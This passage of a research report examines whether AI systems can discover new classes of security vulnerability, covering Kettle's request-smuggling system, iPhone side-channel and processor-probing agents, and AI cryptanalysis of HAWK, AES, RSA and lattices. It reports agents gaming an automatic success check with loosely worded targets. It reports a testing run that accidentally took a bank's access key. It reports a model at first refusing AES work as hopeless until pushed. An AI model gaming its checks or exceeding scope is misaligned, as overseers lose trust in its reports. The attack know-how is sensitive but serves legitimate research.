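The rejected reports may therefore be a better place to look for new classes than the confirmed ones. An odd behaviour in one program is usually harmless, but the same behaviour in twenty programs by different authors could point to a shared assumption that nobody has examined. Anthropic already runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, and an agent could compare the rejected reports across them. Someone would still have to work out whether an attacker could use any pattern it found.

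## Experiments that asked AI for new attack techniques

James Kettle of PortSwigger asked AI to invent unpublished ways of attacking websites and show that they worked. This was a more open task than the audits, which gave models a program and asked them to find serious flaws in it. Kettle built a system for the task, called the HTTP Terminator, and presented it at the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences in August 2026. His experiment is the most direct public test so far of whether AI can do original security research.

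### A field Kettle could judge

Kettle (2026), in *Can AI do novel security research?*, expected critics to argue that the system's discoveries weren't really new. He therefore chose the subject he knew best, request smuggling, which he had researched for four years. In request smuggling, two machines that handle a website's traffic disagree about where one visitor's request ends. According to PortSwigger's short summary of the project, *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), he would know if the system presented public knowledge as a discovery.

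The choice also made success more likely. Kettle had written in 2025 that such disagreements are not hard to find, because the old version of the web protocol is lenient and has thousands of implementations. A good result here may not carry over to fields where there is less left to find.

Kettle also defines what counts as new: a new trigger (a request that makes the two machines disagree), a new kind of disagreement, or a new way of turning a disagreement into a damaging attack. He takes a trigger that works on several different servers as a sign of a significant discovery rather than one team's mistake, which is close to the independence condition used here. He treats every idea as only a lead until it has worked on somebody else's live website. A model that reads one server's code can easily produce original triggers that work only in combinations of machines nobody uses.

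The HTTP Terminator follows Kettle's own research method. It generates ideas, tests them on websites whose owners permit it, tries to prove that the successful ones could do real harm, and then uses each success to generate more ideas.

### Rediscovering an unpublished technique

Kettle first wanted to know how well a model could come up with an original idea. To find out, he used a technique he had invented and tested but never published.

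The technique, which Kettle calls the protocol ruler, detects whether a website's front machine rewrites parts of a request before passing it on. Most servers reject a request if any of its headers (the labelled lines at the top) exceeds a fixed length. If the front machine replaces some characters with a longer sequence, the header reaches the limit sooner. In Kettle's example, the header reached the limit ten bytes early, which revealed the rewriting and how many bytes it added.

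| Models | What Kettle gave them | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The best from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time | A general question about detecting such rewriting | 0% |
| The same | A narrower question that ruled out one obvious answer | 5% |
| The same | The narrower question and a related idea | 0% |
| Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | A related idea again | 30% |

The related idea was the one that had led Kettle to the ruler. Two years earlier, he had worked out whether a server was looking up a domain name by sending it a slightly overlong one and timing the response. He saw that the length limit was the useful part, but the models focused on the timing and proposed more timing attacks. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, and Kettle found that models anchor strongly on everything they are given.

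Repeated attempts can make up for a 5% success rate. If attempts are independent, 45 of them give a 90% chance of at least one success, and at a 30% success rate, seven are enough. But someone or something must then separate the right answer from the wrong ones, and Kettle could do that because he already knew the right answer.

The test has other limits. Kettle knew the answer when he wrote the narrower question, so his wording may have given some of it away. He doesn't report how many attempts he made, or how the newer models did without the related idea, so it's unclear how much of the 30% comes from better models and how much from better use of that idea. No human experts tried the same task. The ruler is a way of gathering information about a website, so the test concerns new techniques, not new classes of vulnerability.

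### Anchoring and the 30,000 ideas

Anchoring caused more trouble when Kettle asked for new triggers in bulk. The models mostly returned old ones, many of which seemed to come straight from his publications. Even the best were not original, but they were obscure enough that a newcomer to the field might have mistaken them for new ones. That is a good reason to be wary when someone without Kettle's background reports that an AI has invented an attack.

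He therefore gave the model very little to anchor on. Researchers often read technical specifications for inspiration, so he took 138 of them, covering the web and email, and split them into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. The model had to produce one to five ideas from each fragment. After he removed duplicates, 30,000 candidate triggers remained. The model presumably still anchored on each fragment, but different fragments led it to different ideas.

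The most productive trigger came from a sentence about how servers should label one kind of response. Kettle says he would never have paid it much attention, because it had nothing to do with requests. The model proposed an elaborate attack based on the label, but the attack failed on every website. A simpler version worked on several different servers and exposed more than 200 websites, including an American bank's.

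This partly answers the worry that a model will inherit a field's blind spots, because a system that works through every sentence of a specification doesn't have to select the interesting ones first. But it needs an efficient way to discard useless ideas, and in Kettle's case nearly all of the ideas were useless.

### How the system tested its ideas

The testing stage ran continuously against about 30,000 websites from a single rented server, sending each site less than one request a second. The system picked an ordinary request that always got the same response, then checked whether the response changed after a candidate trigger had arrived separately. A change meant that one visitor's traffic had affected another's.

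This oracle does not depend on what the changed response looks like, so it can detect kinds of request smuggling that Kettle did not know existed. Revizor, the processor-testing tool, is similar in this respect. A second round of tests then identified which successful triggers belonged to known kinds.

The system confirmed roughly 700 vulnerable targets, or about 2% of the websites. It could also combine triggers with one another and with random changes. Kettle estimates that it would eventually try over a billion variations on each site.

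Even an open-ended oracle detects only violations of the guarantee it was written to check. A bug in Kettle's code once garbled a request, which made an investment website leak the contents of its memory. The system detected this only because the leak happened to change the response in the way the system checked for. Kettle realised that the system must have been causing many other kinds of dangerous behaviour and ignoring them all because they weren't request smuggling. He added a second detector to flag odd-looking responses, such as readable text mixed with binary data.

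### Proving that an attack works

A disagreement between two machines may be harmless, so the third stage had LLM agents try to show real damage, such as receiving a response meant for another visitor. Kettle found the agents' understanding of request smuggling "terrible". Even the most powerful models made beginners' mistakes, such as taking a normal feature of the web protocol for a vulnerability.

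Better instructions did not help, so Kettle stopped letting the agents judge their own success. They still wrote the attack, but code they could not edit checked whether it had worked. At first they got around this check too. Some described the response they were supposed to steal so loosely that their own response matched the description. Kettle fixed these loopholes one at a time until the system produced no false positives. He also started each step with only the evidence and scripts from the previous one, so that one agent's bad reasoning could not mislead the next.

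One part of this stage produced a new technique with very little human help. The attack Kettle had chosen was unreliable on many websites because it depended on a race between two events, and the only known remedy was to send a huge number of requests very quickly. Kettle picked this problem and had an agent propose sixteen improvements, which agents and code then tested on every target. Fifteen failed, but the other removed the race and was extremely effective on every target whose back-end server met one condition.

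Testing on live websites had a cost. While preparing one demonstration, the system accidentally took a long-lived access key belonging to a bank.

### Shared-Parser Confusion

In the last stage, Kettle gave a model the evidence for each confirmed finding and asked it what had happened and whether the explanation had wider consequences. Automatic testing of the resulting new triggers led to only a few small findings. Ideas for entirely different attacks went into a list for Kettle to read. He had added the list as an afterthought, but it contained what he considers one of the project's most significant discoveries.

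While analysing one of the many successes with the response label, the model pointed out that the rule about the label was written for responses, and that a server using the same code to read requests would wrongly apply the rule to them. In some runs, it also suggested that an attacker could reach any response-handling feature by putting it in a request. Kettle recognised how widely this might apply, checked it and named it Shared-Parser Confusion, in which a server that reads requests and responses with shared code may obey instructions in a visitor's request that are meant only for responses.

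The idea also explained why some servers he had seen earlier acted on an instruction to set a cookie when it arrived in a request, even though that instruction belongs in a response.

PortSwigger calls this "a genuinely new class of vulnerability". Kettle's full paper makes the slightly more cautious claim that it is a novel attack concept. The result is mixed under the three conditions used in this report.

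There is good evidence of independence, because the response label caused trouble on several servers built by different teams. The broken assumption is that a visitor can reach only the features meant for requests, and its originality is less certain. The nearest earlier work Kettle found is an attack on the Apache web server that Orange Tsai described in 2024. According to Thinkst's summary of Tsai's talk, *Confusion Attacks* (2024), Apache's dozens of modules all work on one large shared record of each request, though none fully accounts for how the others work. Kettle says this overlaps only partly with his own finding, and that Tsai focused on Apache and did not extend the idea to other servers.

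The condition on defences is the hardest to meet. The damaging attacks demonstrated so far all use request smuggling, and the existing remedy, a newer protocol between the two machines, stops them. That remedy might not help if an attacker misused another response feature within a single server, but Kettle has only predicted such attacks. On the published evidence, the response label is a new technique and Shared-Parser Confusion is a strong candidate for a new class. A damaging attack outside request smuggling, on servers from two or more developers, would confirm that it is one.

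The model identified the suspect assumption, and Kettle recognized that it mattered. "Neither of us would have discovered it alone," Kettle writes.

### What the system did on its own

| Result | The system's part | Human part | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many new triggers | Proposed and confirmed them | Built the system | Techniques if they work on several servers, otherwise instances |
| Servers that mishandle a request stating its length twice, even when both lengths match | Proposed it, and later proved it | Noticed the behaviour, exploited it first and repaired the test | Technique |
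| The remedy for the timing race | Proposed and confirmed it | Chose the problem | Technique |
| Response forking | Set off the odd behaviour | Worked out what it was | Unproven |
| Shared-Parser Confusion | Proposed the general idea in some runs | Recognised and validated it | Candidate class |

Kettle lists the first three results as autonomous, but the second relied partly on people. His detector had flagged strange behaviour on a server belonging to Meta, and he investigated it by hand. Two collaborators then scanned for the same behaviour and broke into a login server. Kettle looked into why his own system had missed that server and found that a bug in the testing code had been spoiling every request of this kind. Once he fixed it, the system confirmed many ideas that it had generated months earlier, one of which worked on most of a bank's public infrastructure.

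*Response forking* is the second candidate for a new class. Kettle's detector for odd responses flagged a website that answered one request with two responses. He calls this effectively a new class of request smuggling because it does not need two machines to disagree about a request's length. In theory it could cause visitors to receive each other's pages, but it did not on that website, and he has not found another where it does. With no proven harm and only one affected site, it can't yet count as a class or even a technique.

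Kettle widened the detector again to look for more cases of response forking, and it caught a previously unknown flaw in Apache Traffic Server, which is widely used web infrastructure. The developers have since patched the flaw. Luck played a large part in the discovery, because the model didn't follow its instructions and generated a different sort of attack, which a random alteration then made work.

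At each step in that chain, Kettle studied a finding and oversaw a change to the code. When he tried to automate the follow-up, the model made useful small connections but struggled with larger ones that he could see, even when he pushed it. He concludes that a researcher can leave the other stages to run but adds the most by stepping in at the follow-up. PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026) mentions a similar result from the security company elttam, whose researchers found six ways to run their own code in a program called Flowise. Models helped them much more with exploring variations, once a person had picked a promising direction, than with finding subtle bugs independently.

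### Who has checked the claims

Kettle designed the system, defined novelty and judged the results. His employer, PortSwigger, also has a commercial interest in them. In May, three months before the research was published, the company paid for a podcast interview about turning the research into a product (Wilson, 2026, *James Kettle built an AI hacker*). *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* (Hughes, 2026), a post on PortSwigger's site, says the work helped shape Burp AT, the company's new AI testing tool.

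The two outside assessments are favourable, but both are based on Kettle's account, not on a repeat of the experiment. PentesterLab, which sells security training, called the web research good and thought the method was the more important lesson. Wilson (2026) concluded in *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs*, a later episode on the same podcast network, that AI can do novel research, though not from a single request.

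Responses from the affected organizations confirm that the vulnerabilities were real. Apache's developers issued a patch, BeyondTrust asked for help reproducing a flaw in its products, and the bank traced its exposure to a misconfigured Citrix product. But a vendor doesn't need to decide whether an attack is new. The best evidence on that question is still Kettle's knowledge of the field and his published source code, which lets others look for earlier examples.

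Even on a strict reading, Kettle, working alone with one AI system, has produced at least two or three results that would have belonged among the 63 nominations for PortSwigger's 2025 list. However, he was already producing award-winning techniques before he had AI help.

### SCAgent: side channels on the iPhone

Request smuggling suits automation because each attempt either makes a website mix up its visitors or doesn't. Side channels are noisier, so an experiment published in May 2026 made measurement part of the test. The paper, *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes SCAgent, a system that looks for ways an ordinary iPhone app with no special permissions could learn what the phone's owner is doing in other apps.

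One language model reads Apple's documentation and proposes things that such an app could measure. A second checks that each proposal is consistent with the documentation and possible for an app running in the background. The system then tries the measurement on a real phone and keeps it only if

accuracy ≥ 2 × accuracy of random guessing.

Random guessing among 100 websites is right 1% of the time, so a measurement needs only 2% accuracy to pass. This low threshold is meant to weed out useless proposals before a fuller evaluation. The system summarises why proposals were rejected and passes the summary to the first model, which then makes ten more proposals. The system stops when fewer than a fifth of a batch succeed.

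With Google's Gemini 3 Pro in both roles, SCAgent made 80 proposals and accepted 39, covering 24 system interfaces. It rejected 30 because they revealed too little, ten because the iPhone blocks them and one as a duplicate. Xu and colleagues also tried GPT-4o and Grok 3, but the counts for those models do not add up. For GPT-4o, for instance, they list 34 acceptances and 36 rejections from 60 proposals.

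Some of the accepted measurements were very informative. The amount of free disk space changes slightly as apps save temporary files, and it was enough on its own to identify which of 100 apps was open with 93.1% accuracy. Another measurement is how long a small job takes on the graphics processor, because the job runs more slowly when other apps are using the processor.

| Measurements used | Identifying one of 100 apps | Identifying one of 100 websites |
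|---|---|---|
| Best earlier study | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| All of SCAgent's | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| Only those absent from earlier iPhone studies | 95.0% | 90.1% |

The last row matters most for novelty because it shows that, with every previously reported channel removed, the new ones worked about as well as the best earlier attack. Blocking only the known channels would therefore not protect users much. Accuracy would probably be lower in everyday use, when people also open apps and websites outside the list of 100. A smaller test on a recent version of iOS still reached 96.5% accuracy for websites and 82.0% for apps.

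SCAgent also helped choose which user actions to spy on. An agent explored popular apps and considered 1,433 possible actions, and a language model flagged those that would reveal something private. The researchers tested 18 of the flagged actions, including turning on pregnancy tracking in a health app. Using only the new channels, the system could tell each app's six tested actions apart at least 92% of the time. Earlier studies had nearly always relied on people to specify the private information to target, so this is a modest step towards an auditor that can write part of its own threat model.

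None of these findings is a new class of vulnerability. Xu and colleagues say that the underlying effects, such as slowdowns when programs compete for hardware, are not conceptually new. Their new channels are measurements that nobody had reported as exploitable on iPhones under the same conditions. The channels count as new instances because they break the same assumption as earlier side channels and affect one company's system. The timing measurements could become techniques if they also work on other makers' phones. The experiment started from the 11 channels in earlier studies, which may have led the model to propose similar ones, given what Kettle found about anchoring. The researchers reported the channels to Apple in January 2026.

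### ProcReverser: experiments on unfamiliar processors

Agents are also starting to run processor experiments like the one that misled Fogh about Meltdown. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that works out hidden properties of a processor by running programs on it. The system investigates 26 questions posed by people rather than looking for new attacks. All 26 come from what researchers already know about the conditions for Spectre, such as whether one program's branch history affects another's.

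One agent designs an experiment, a second reviews it, a third writes the program, a fourth diagnoses failures and a fifth interprets the measurements. Before the experiment runs, the designer has to state the competing explanations and what each one predicts. The oracle, a further check written in ordinary code, then compares the measurements with those predictions and sends the experiment back if the measurements don't distinguish between the explanations.

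The researchers could verify the answers to 16 questions on one commercial chip, the XuanTie C910, and 20 on a simulated processor. They made five attempts at each:

| Set-up | Correct on the C910 | Correct on the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 17.5% | 18.0% |
| One agent with the evidence check | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Five agents | 68.8% | 72.0% |
| Five agents with the evidence check | 81.3% | 83.0% |

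Dividing the work made the bigger difference, but it required about four times as much language-model use. On a second commercial chip, the SiFive P550, the system answered 23 of the 26 questions and left three undetermined for lack of evidence. The researchers had no full set of reference answers for that chip, so the results are stronger evidence that the system can adapt to new hardware than that its conclusions are right.

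In one case, the evidence check prevented a wrong conclusion. The agents had to determine whether a simulated processor used prefetching, which means loading data into its cache before a program requests it. Their test program read data in order and then in shuffled order, and the shuffled read took more than twice as long. Without the check, the agents ran three more versions of this test, kept finding a time difference and wrongly concluded that prefetching was on. With the check, the code detected that the agents had not run the other comparison in their plan, which tested whether data the program had not touched was already in the cache. It almost never was, and the system correctly concluded that prefetching was off.

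ProcReverser reports no new vulnerability, so there is no finding to grade for novelty. It failed in all five attempts to measure how far ahead the C910 processor works before discarding the results, a measurement central to Spectre-type attacks. But many original ideas about processors will need experiments like these to confirm them. Purpose-built fuzzers such as TREVEX have a better record so far at finding the flaws themselves.

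### Cheap ideas and automatic checks

These projects had little trouble generating ideas. Kettle got 30,000 ideas from one type of source and never needed the other types he had planned to use. SCAgent found 39 working measurements in 80 tries. PentesterLab describes a similar pattern at WorkOS, a software company that uses a language model to look for faulty permission checks. Because repeated scans are cheap and human review is expensive, the company puts much of its effort into validating what the model reports.

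The automatic check therefore limits what such a system can find. The bug in Kettle's testing code hid a whole family of good ideas for months, and a better model would not have revealed them. No automatic check could assess Shared-Parser Confusion, the most original idea from any of these experiments, and it was kept because Kettle happened to be reading the list.

A system might eventually extend its own checks. Kettle regrets hard-coding his definitions of odd behaviour. He thinks the system might have done more of the follow-up by itself if he had stored them as data it could add to. It would then have had to deal with many more false alarms. He advises researchers who would rather not compete with AI to choose a topic where automatic evaluation is extremely difficult.

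## What AI cryptanalysis adds

Cryptanalysis, the search for attacks on ciphers and other cryptographic methods, is easier to check automatically than almost any other kind of security research. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Cryptographers define security as a game with exact rules, such as recovering a secret key after seeing a limited number of encrypted messages. A program can run a proposed attack against a fresh key and check whether it wins, and any attack that wins counts, however inelegant. Researchers also publish their attacks, so specialists can usually tell whether a result is new.

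But the rules also fix in advance what the attacker can see. Kocher's timing attack and the 1996 fault attack on RSA succeeded by using information outside such rules, which didn't cover how long a computation takes or what a malfunctioning chip outputs. An AI system that works within the rules may find a new attack, but it won't discover that the rules leave something out.

### HAWK

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found thousands of software flaws for Anthropic, also found a serious weakness in HAWK, a method for making digital signatures. Browsers use such signatures to check that a website is genuine. HAWK was meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signature methods now in use. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review, but no product used it yet.

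HAWK is based on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with very many dimensions. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, HAWK starts with a highly structured lattice and disguises it. Its security depends on how hard it is to recognise that two lattices are the same shape seen in different ways. The attack uses a symmetry of HAWK's lattice, a way of moving the points that leaves the grid unchanged, to leave an attacker fewer possibilities to search.

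*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, describes this as the difference between an impractical attack and one that takes a few hours on one server.

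Larger versions are still out of reach, but the attack roughly halves the exponent, so a key meant to withstand 2¹²⁸ operations would withstand only about 2⁶⁴. Doubling the key size would have restored the margin, but HAWK would then have lost much of its advantage over its competitors, so the designers withdrew it from the competition.

The discovery took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked as a team, reading the literature, doing mathematics and running experiments. The Anthropic researcher who supervised them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. The researcher mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

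Two of the agents looked into the decisive idea. One wrongly dismissed it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. A second investigator might also have helped Fogh when his test for Meltdown failed.

### Seven rounds of AES

The Advanced Encryption Standard, AES, has protected much of the world's data since 2001. Its most basic version scrambles data in ten rounds. Nobody has a practical attack on all ten, so cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the safety margin. Mythos Preview made a line of attack from 2013 against seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures the running time.

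The attack precomputes a huge table of intermediate results and then looks for matches. At one stage, the earlier version had to try 256 possible values and look each one up. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker can skip the guess. It called this step the Möbius Bridge. The fingerprint takes extra work to compute, but the model found ways to reduce the work elsewhere to compensate.

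The attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take about 1.3 quadrillion years at a billion messages a second. The attack does not affect full AES.

How the model found the speed-up is more informative about AI auditors than the speed-up itself. At first it would not work on the problem, saying that AES was the most studied cipher in existence and there was nothing easy to find. That was a sensible summary of expert opinion, but it could have ended the project. After a researcher told the model that models tended to think the task impossible and needed a lot of prompting, it rewrote its own set-up to search for new ideas. Over the next three days it received three more substantive messages, which told it to stop looking for easy results and not to switch to another cipher.

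Anthropic calls the discovery almost entirely autonomous. That seems fair for the mathematics, since the researcher's messages contained none. But the researcher chose the target and decided what would count as success, and the model would have stopped if the researcher had not persisted.

The AES attack was also harder to confirm than to find. The model found it in a week, but two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Nobody can check it the way anyone can check the HAWK attack, by running it on the small version and seeing whether it recovers a key, because the AES attack can't be run.

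Other attacks from the same project are easier to test. LEA is a 24-round cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of its rounds required 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while Mythos Preview's needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of another cipher, Serpent. Neither attack affects the full cipher, and Anthropic did not explain either method when it announced the attacks.

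### Did the HAWK attack need new mathematics?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considers the HAWK attack meaningful but thinks it extends well-known tools without inventing fundamentally new mathematics. He is less impressed by the AES result, which he sees as a modest theoretical improvement. Anthropic describes the work as research at the level of top experts, and Birch calls the HAWK result "genuinely new mathematics".

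These descriptions are more compatible than they sound. Top experts also spend most of their time extending known tools, and a symmetry that nobody had exploited can be a new mathematical finding even if standard methods lead to it. The disagreement is over how large the advance was.

Evidence from HAWK's designers and the people who had tried to break it mostly supports Green. Researchers had already proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would make an attack possible, but they had not settled whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice. Daan van Gent, who had worked towards an attack with Ludo Pulles, believes only one modest step was missing. Leo Ducas, one of the designers, says three or four earlier attacks came very close, and that finding the right direction is the harder part.

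According to Leiden University, a person reached similar results later the same week. That suggests the step was within human reach, though an attack is much easier to find once you know one exists. Van Gent's judgement was also made in hindsight. The missing step may look modest now, but specialists had not found it in two years.

Few of the historical discoveries would count as new if that required new mathematics. The 1996 fault attack recovers an RSA key by finding a common divisor, which the ancient Greeks knew how to do. Kocher's timing attack needed ordinary statistics, and SQL injection needed no mathematics. These attacks were original because their discoverers saw that an assumption was false.

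By that criterion, the attack on HAWK is also a new instance of a known class. People had already identified a condition that would make the scheme vulnerable, and the model showed that the condition held. The attack does not carry over to other lattice schemes, although it did eliminate a design that might have become a standard.

The AES result is harder to classify because full AES still meets its security claim, which leaves no vulnerability to grade. The Möbius Bridge is a new method, and it would count as a technique if it also sped up attacks on other ciphers.

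### Findings from CryptanalysisBench

In the same month, Fluri and colleagues, including Anthropic researchers, published a benchmark of 191 cryptographic designs, most of them from four NIST competitions. Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of the designs, and the group knew of none on the other 142. An agent receives a design's source code and has to submit a script that wins the security game.

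The five models they tested broke between 32 and 42 of the 49. Some of those successes may come from memory, so the researchers read the models' work and found that in many cases a model had reached a different attack or a variant of the published one. The models also broke between 6 and 12 of the other 142 at full strength. NIST had eliminated many of these designs early and few people had examined them since, which makes this result less surprising. In some cases, the models attacked weak code that had resulted from a vague specification.

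Two findings were new as far as the researchers knew. One was a design flaw in SpoC, a method for encrypting data and detecting tampering. The flaw lets an attacker recover the whole 128-bit key after two requests. Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5, each found it, which suggests that it was not hard to find once somebody looked, though two models from one company are not very independent.

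Mythos 5's other finding was an attack on KINDI, an encryption scheme whose designers had published a proof of its security. The attack uses the way the receiver reacts when decrypting messages, and it exposed an error in the proof. Bleichenbacher and Vaudenay had exploited the same kind of leak in other schemes around the turn of the century, so the KINDI flaw, like the one in SpoC, is a new instance of a known class.

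An auditor can find an error like the one in KINDI's proof by checking the proof carefully. To find a gap like the one Vaudenay exploited, the auditor also has to ask what a proof leaves out.

### Cheaper attacks on RSA

In November, Google DeepMind reported two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA keys, which are now used mainly in old systems. According to *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026), the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found easier ways to forge signatures and to split a key's public number into its two secret primes. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

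The attacks still require substantial resources. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that one forgery takes about four billion requests and that DeepMind reduced computing costs by a factor of 3.5. Cryptographers already considered keys of this length too short. Both results are best classed as techniques, because they are new ways of exploiting a known weakness and could work against any product that still uses such keys.

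A more eye-catching but less novel RSA result came from skilled engineering with a known method, so there is no new flaw to grade. In September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, explains that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors. The job took ten days and used about 30 years of processor time, equivalent to around 1,100 processors running throughout. It was the second factoring record in 16 days, but Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes that ordinary computers still cannot break a 2,048-bit key.

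### Green's October forecast

Cryptography was missing from a list of 376 AI-generated papers that OpenAI released in October, which made Birch wonder what the companies were finding in private. Green was already worried and, in a comment that Willison quoted that month in *51 posts tagged “ai-security-research”*, gave a 15% chance that people would in effect lose confidence in existing public-key encryption and a 1% chance that secure public-key encryption is impossible altogether. His main concern was that AI can produce surprises far faster than people can replace standards.

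In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) was more optimistic because cryptographers tend to build in much more protection than they think they need. That argument is more convincing for ciphers such as AES, where designers can add rounds, than for public-key methods, which depend on a few mathematical problems staying hard.

Green also tried to measure how hard people had looked for attacks on those problems. *Measuring Human Cryptanalysis Effort* (Schneier, 2026) describes how Green directed AI models to sort roughly 16,000 papers and estimate the research time behind them. By this measure, lattices have only recently overtaken elliptic curves, the basis of much of today's encryption. Green's team warns that these rough estimates may greatly overstate the time people spent.

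### Lattices again, and weaknesses kept secret

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from an internal research version of Claude. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three support the security of lattice-based encryption. The fourth describes a way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices, the kind used in NIST's new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

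The attack means that if designers scaled up these lattices in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. It does not threaten the current standards. Attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group has 21 members, including Green and Dan Boneh, who helped discover the 1996 fault attack.

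This result comes closest to a new class of vulnerability among those published. It exploits a kind of structure that several cryptographic systems share, and switching to unstructured lattices, which are less efficient, might protect them all. But cryptographers already knew that structure could give attackers more to work with, and the threat is only theoretical so far because nobody has a practical attack.

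Two days later, the US National Security Agency advised operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but officials saw no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and have not said whether they found the same weaknesses.

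*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred from the government's advice that widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. If he is right, the discovery could meet all three conditions for a new class. Independent teams have built many products on the assumption that these curves are secure, nobody had publicly disproved that assumption, and the only real defence may be to replace the curves. But the weakness could also be a faster version of a known attack, and the companies have not said how much their researchers contributed.

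| Result | How outsiders can check it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Run it on the smallest version | Instance |
| Seven-round AES | Check the mathematics | Possible technique |
| Thirteen-round LEA | Run it, once Anthropic publishes it | Cannot be graded yet |
| SpoC and KINDI | Run the attacks | Instances |
| RSA-1024 | Check the methods, since full attacks are costly | Techniques |
| Structured lattices | Check the mathematics | Theoretical candidate for a class |
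| Undisclosed weaknesses | Not possible yet | Cannot be graded |

By December, both companies had good reason to keep their most important cryptographic findings secret. The lack of a publicly confirmed new class of vulnerability is therefore now weaker evidence that AI cannot find one.

### Proofs of stated conjectures

AI's results in mathematics weaken the argument that models are held back because they can only recombine what they have read. *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (Hutchison, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours, and how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in about 41 days. Generations of mathematicians had failed to settle either problem. OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long some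 logic problems take to solve, and researchers have since used that work to speed up attacks on structured lattices slightly. If the proofs only recombine known ideas, then recombination can achieve far more than sceptics suggest, and any new constructions in the proofs would weaken the sceptics' case further. But in each case somebody had already stated the problem exactly, and a computer could check the finished proofs for Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The people who discovered Spectre first had to think of asking whether a processor's discarded work could reveal a secret, which was not on any list of open problems. Revizor's written models help with this step by giving a machine a definite claim to refute.

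## Whether AI-led hardening gives false assurance

In late August 2026, curl appeared nearly free of vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email on August 23 that reports were arriving slowly and that his team had confirmed no new vulnerabilities for a week. The next day he posted that Mythos reported that it could find no more flaws and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list.

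AISLE then ran its own AI system on curl and had sent 29 reports by the following day, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Curl's security team accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort works for AISLE and was advertising its product, but Stenberg had published the empty results first, and curl's developers judged the reports.

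Three weeks later, though Anthropic's model had just found nothing, a researcher at the company reported a much worse flaw. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) describes it as a use-after-free, a classic error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could use the flaw to run code on the victim's machine. The curl project rated it "high", a grade it had given only two others since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

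None of these flaws appears to belong to a new class, so an audit can give false assurance even about familiar kinds of flaw, and the problem is worse for unfamiliar ones. To use invented numbers, suppose a program has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw of a known kind, which an auditor would catch 80% of the time. Of every 100 such programs, 60 pass the audit and 10 of those still contain a flaw, so a clean result lowers the chance from 50% to about 17%. Now suppose the program also has a 10% chance of containing a flaw of an unknown class, which the auditor would catch 2% of the time. A clean result lowers that chance only to 9.8%, so anyone who assumes that the second risk has shrunk as much as the first has false assurance.

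### Estimating what is still unseen

Ecologists also have to estimate what they have missed. Someone who traps insects in a rainforest catches common species many times and rare ones once or never. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' statistics to software testing. Each test input is treated like a trapped insect, and the program's behavior on that input, such as the path it takes through the code, is treated as the insect's species.

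The simplest tool is the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next finding is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ findings so far.

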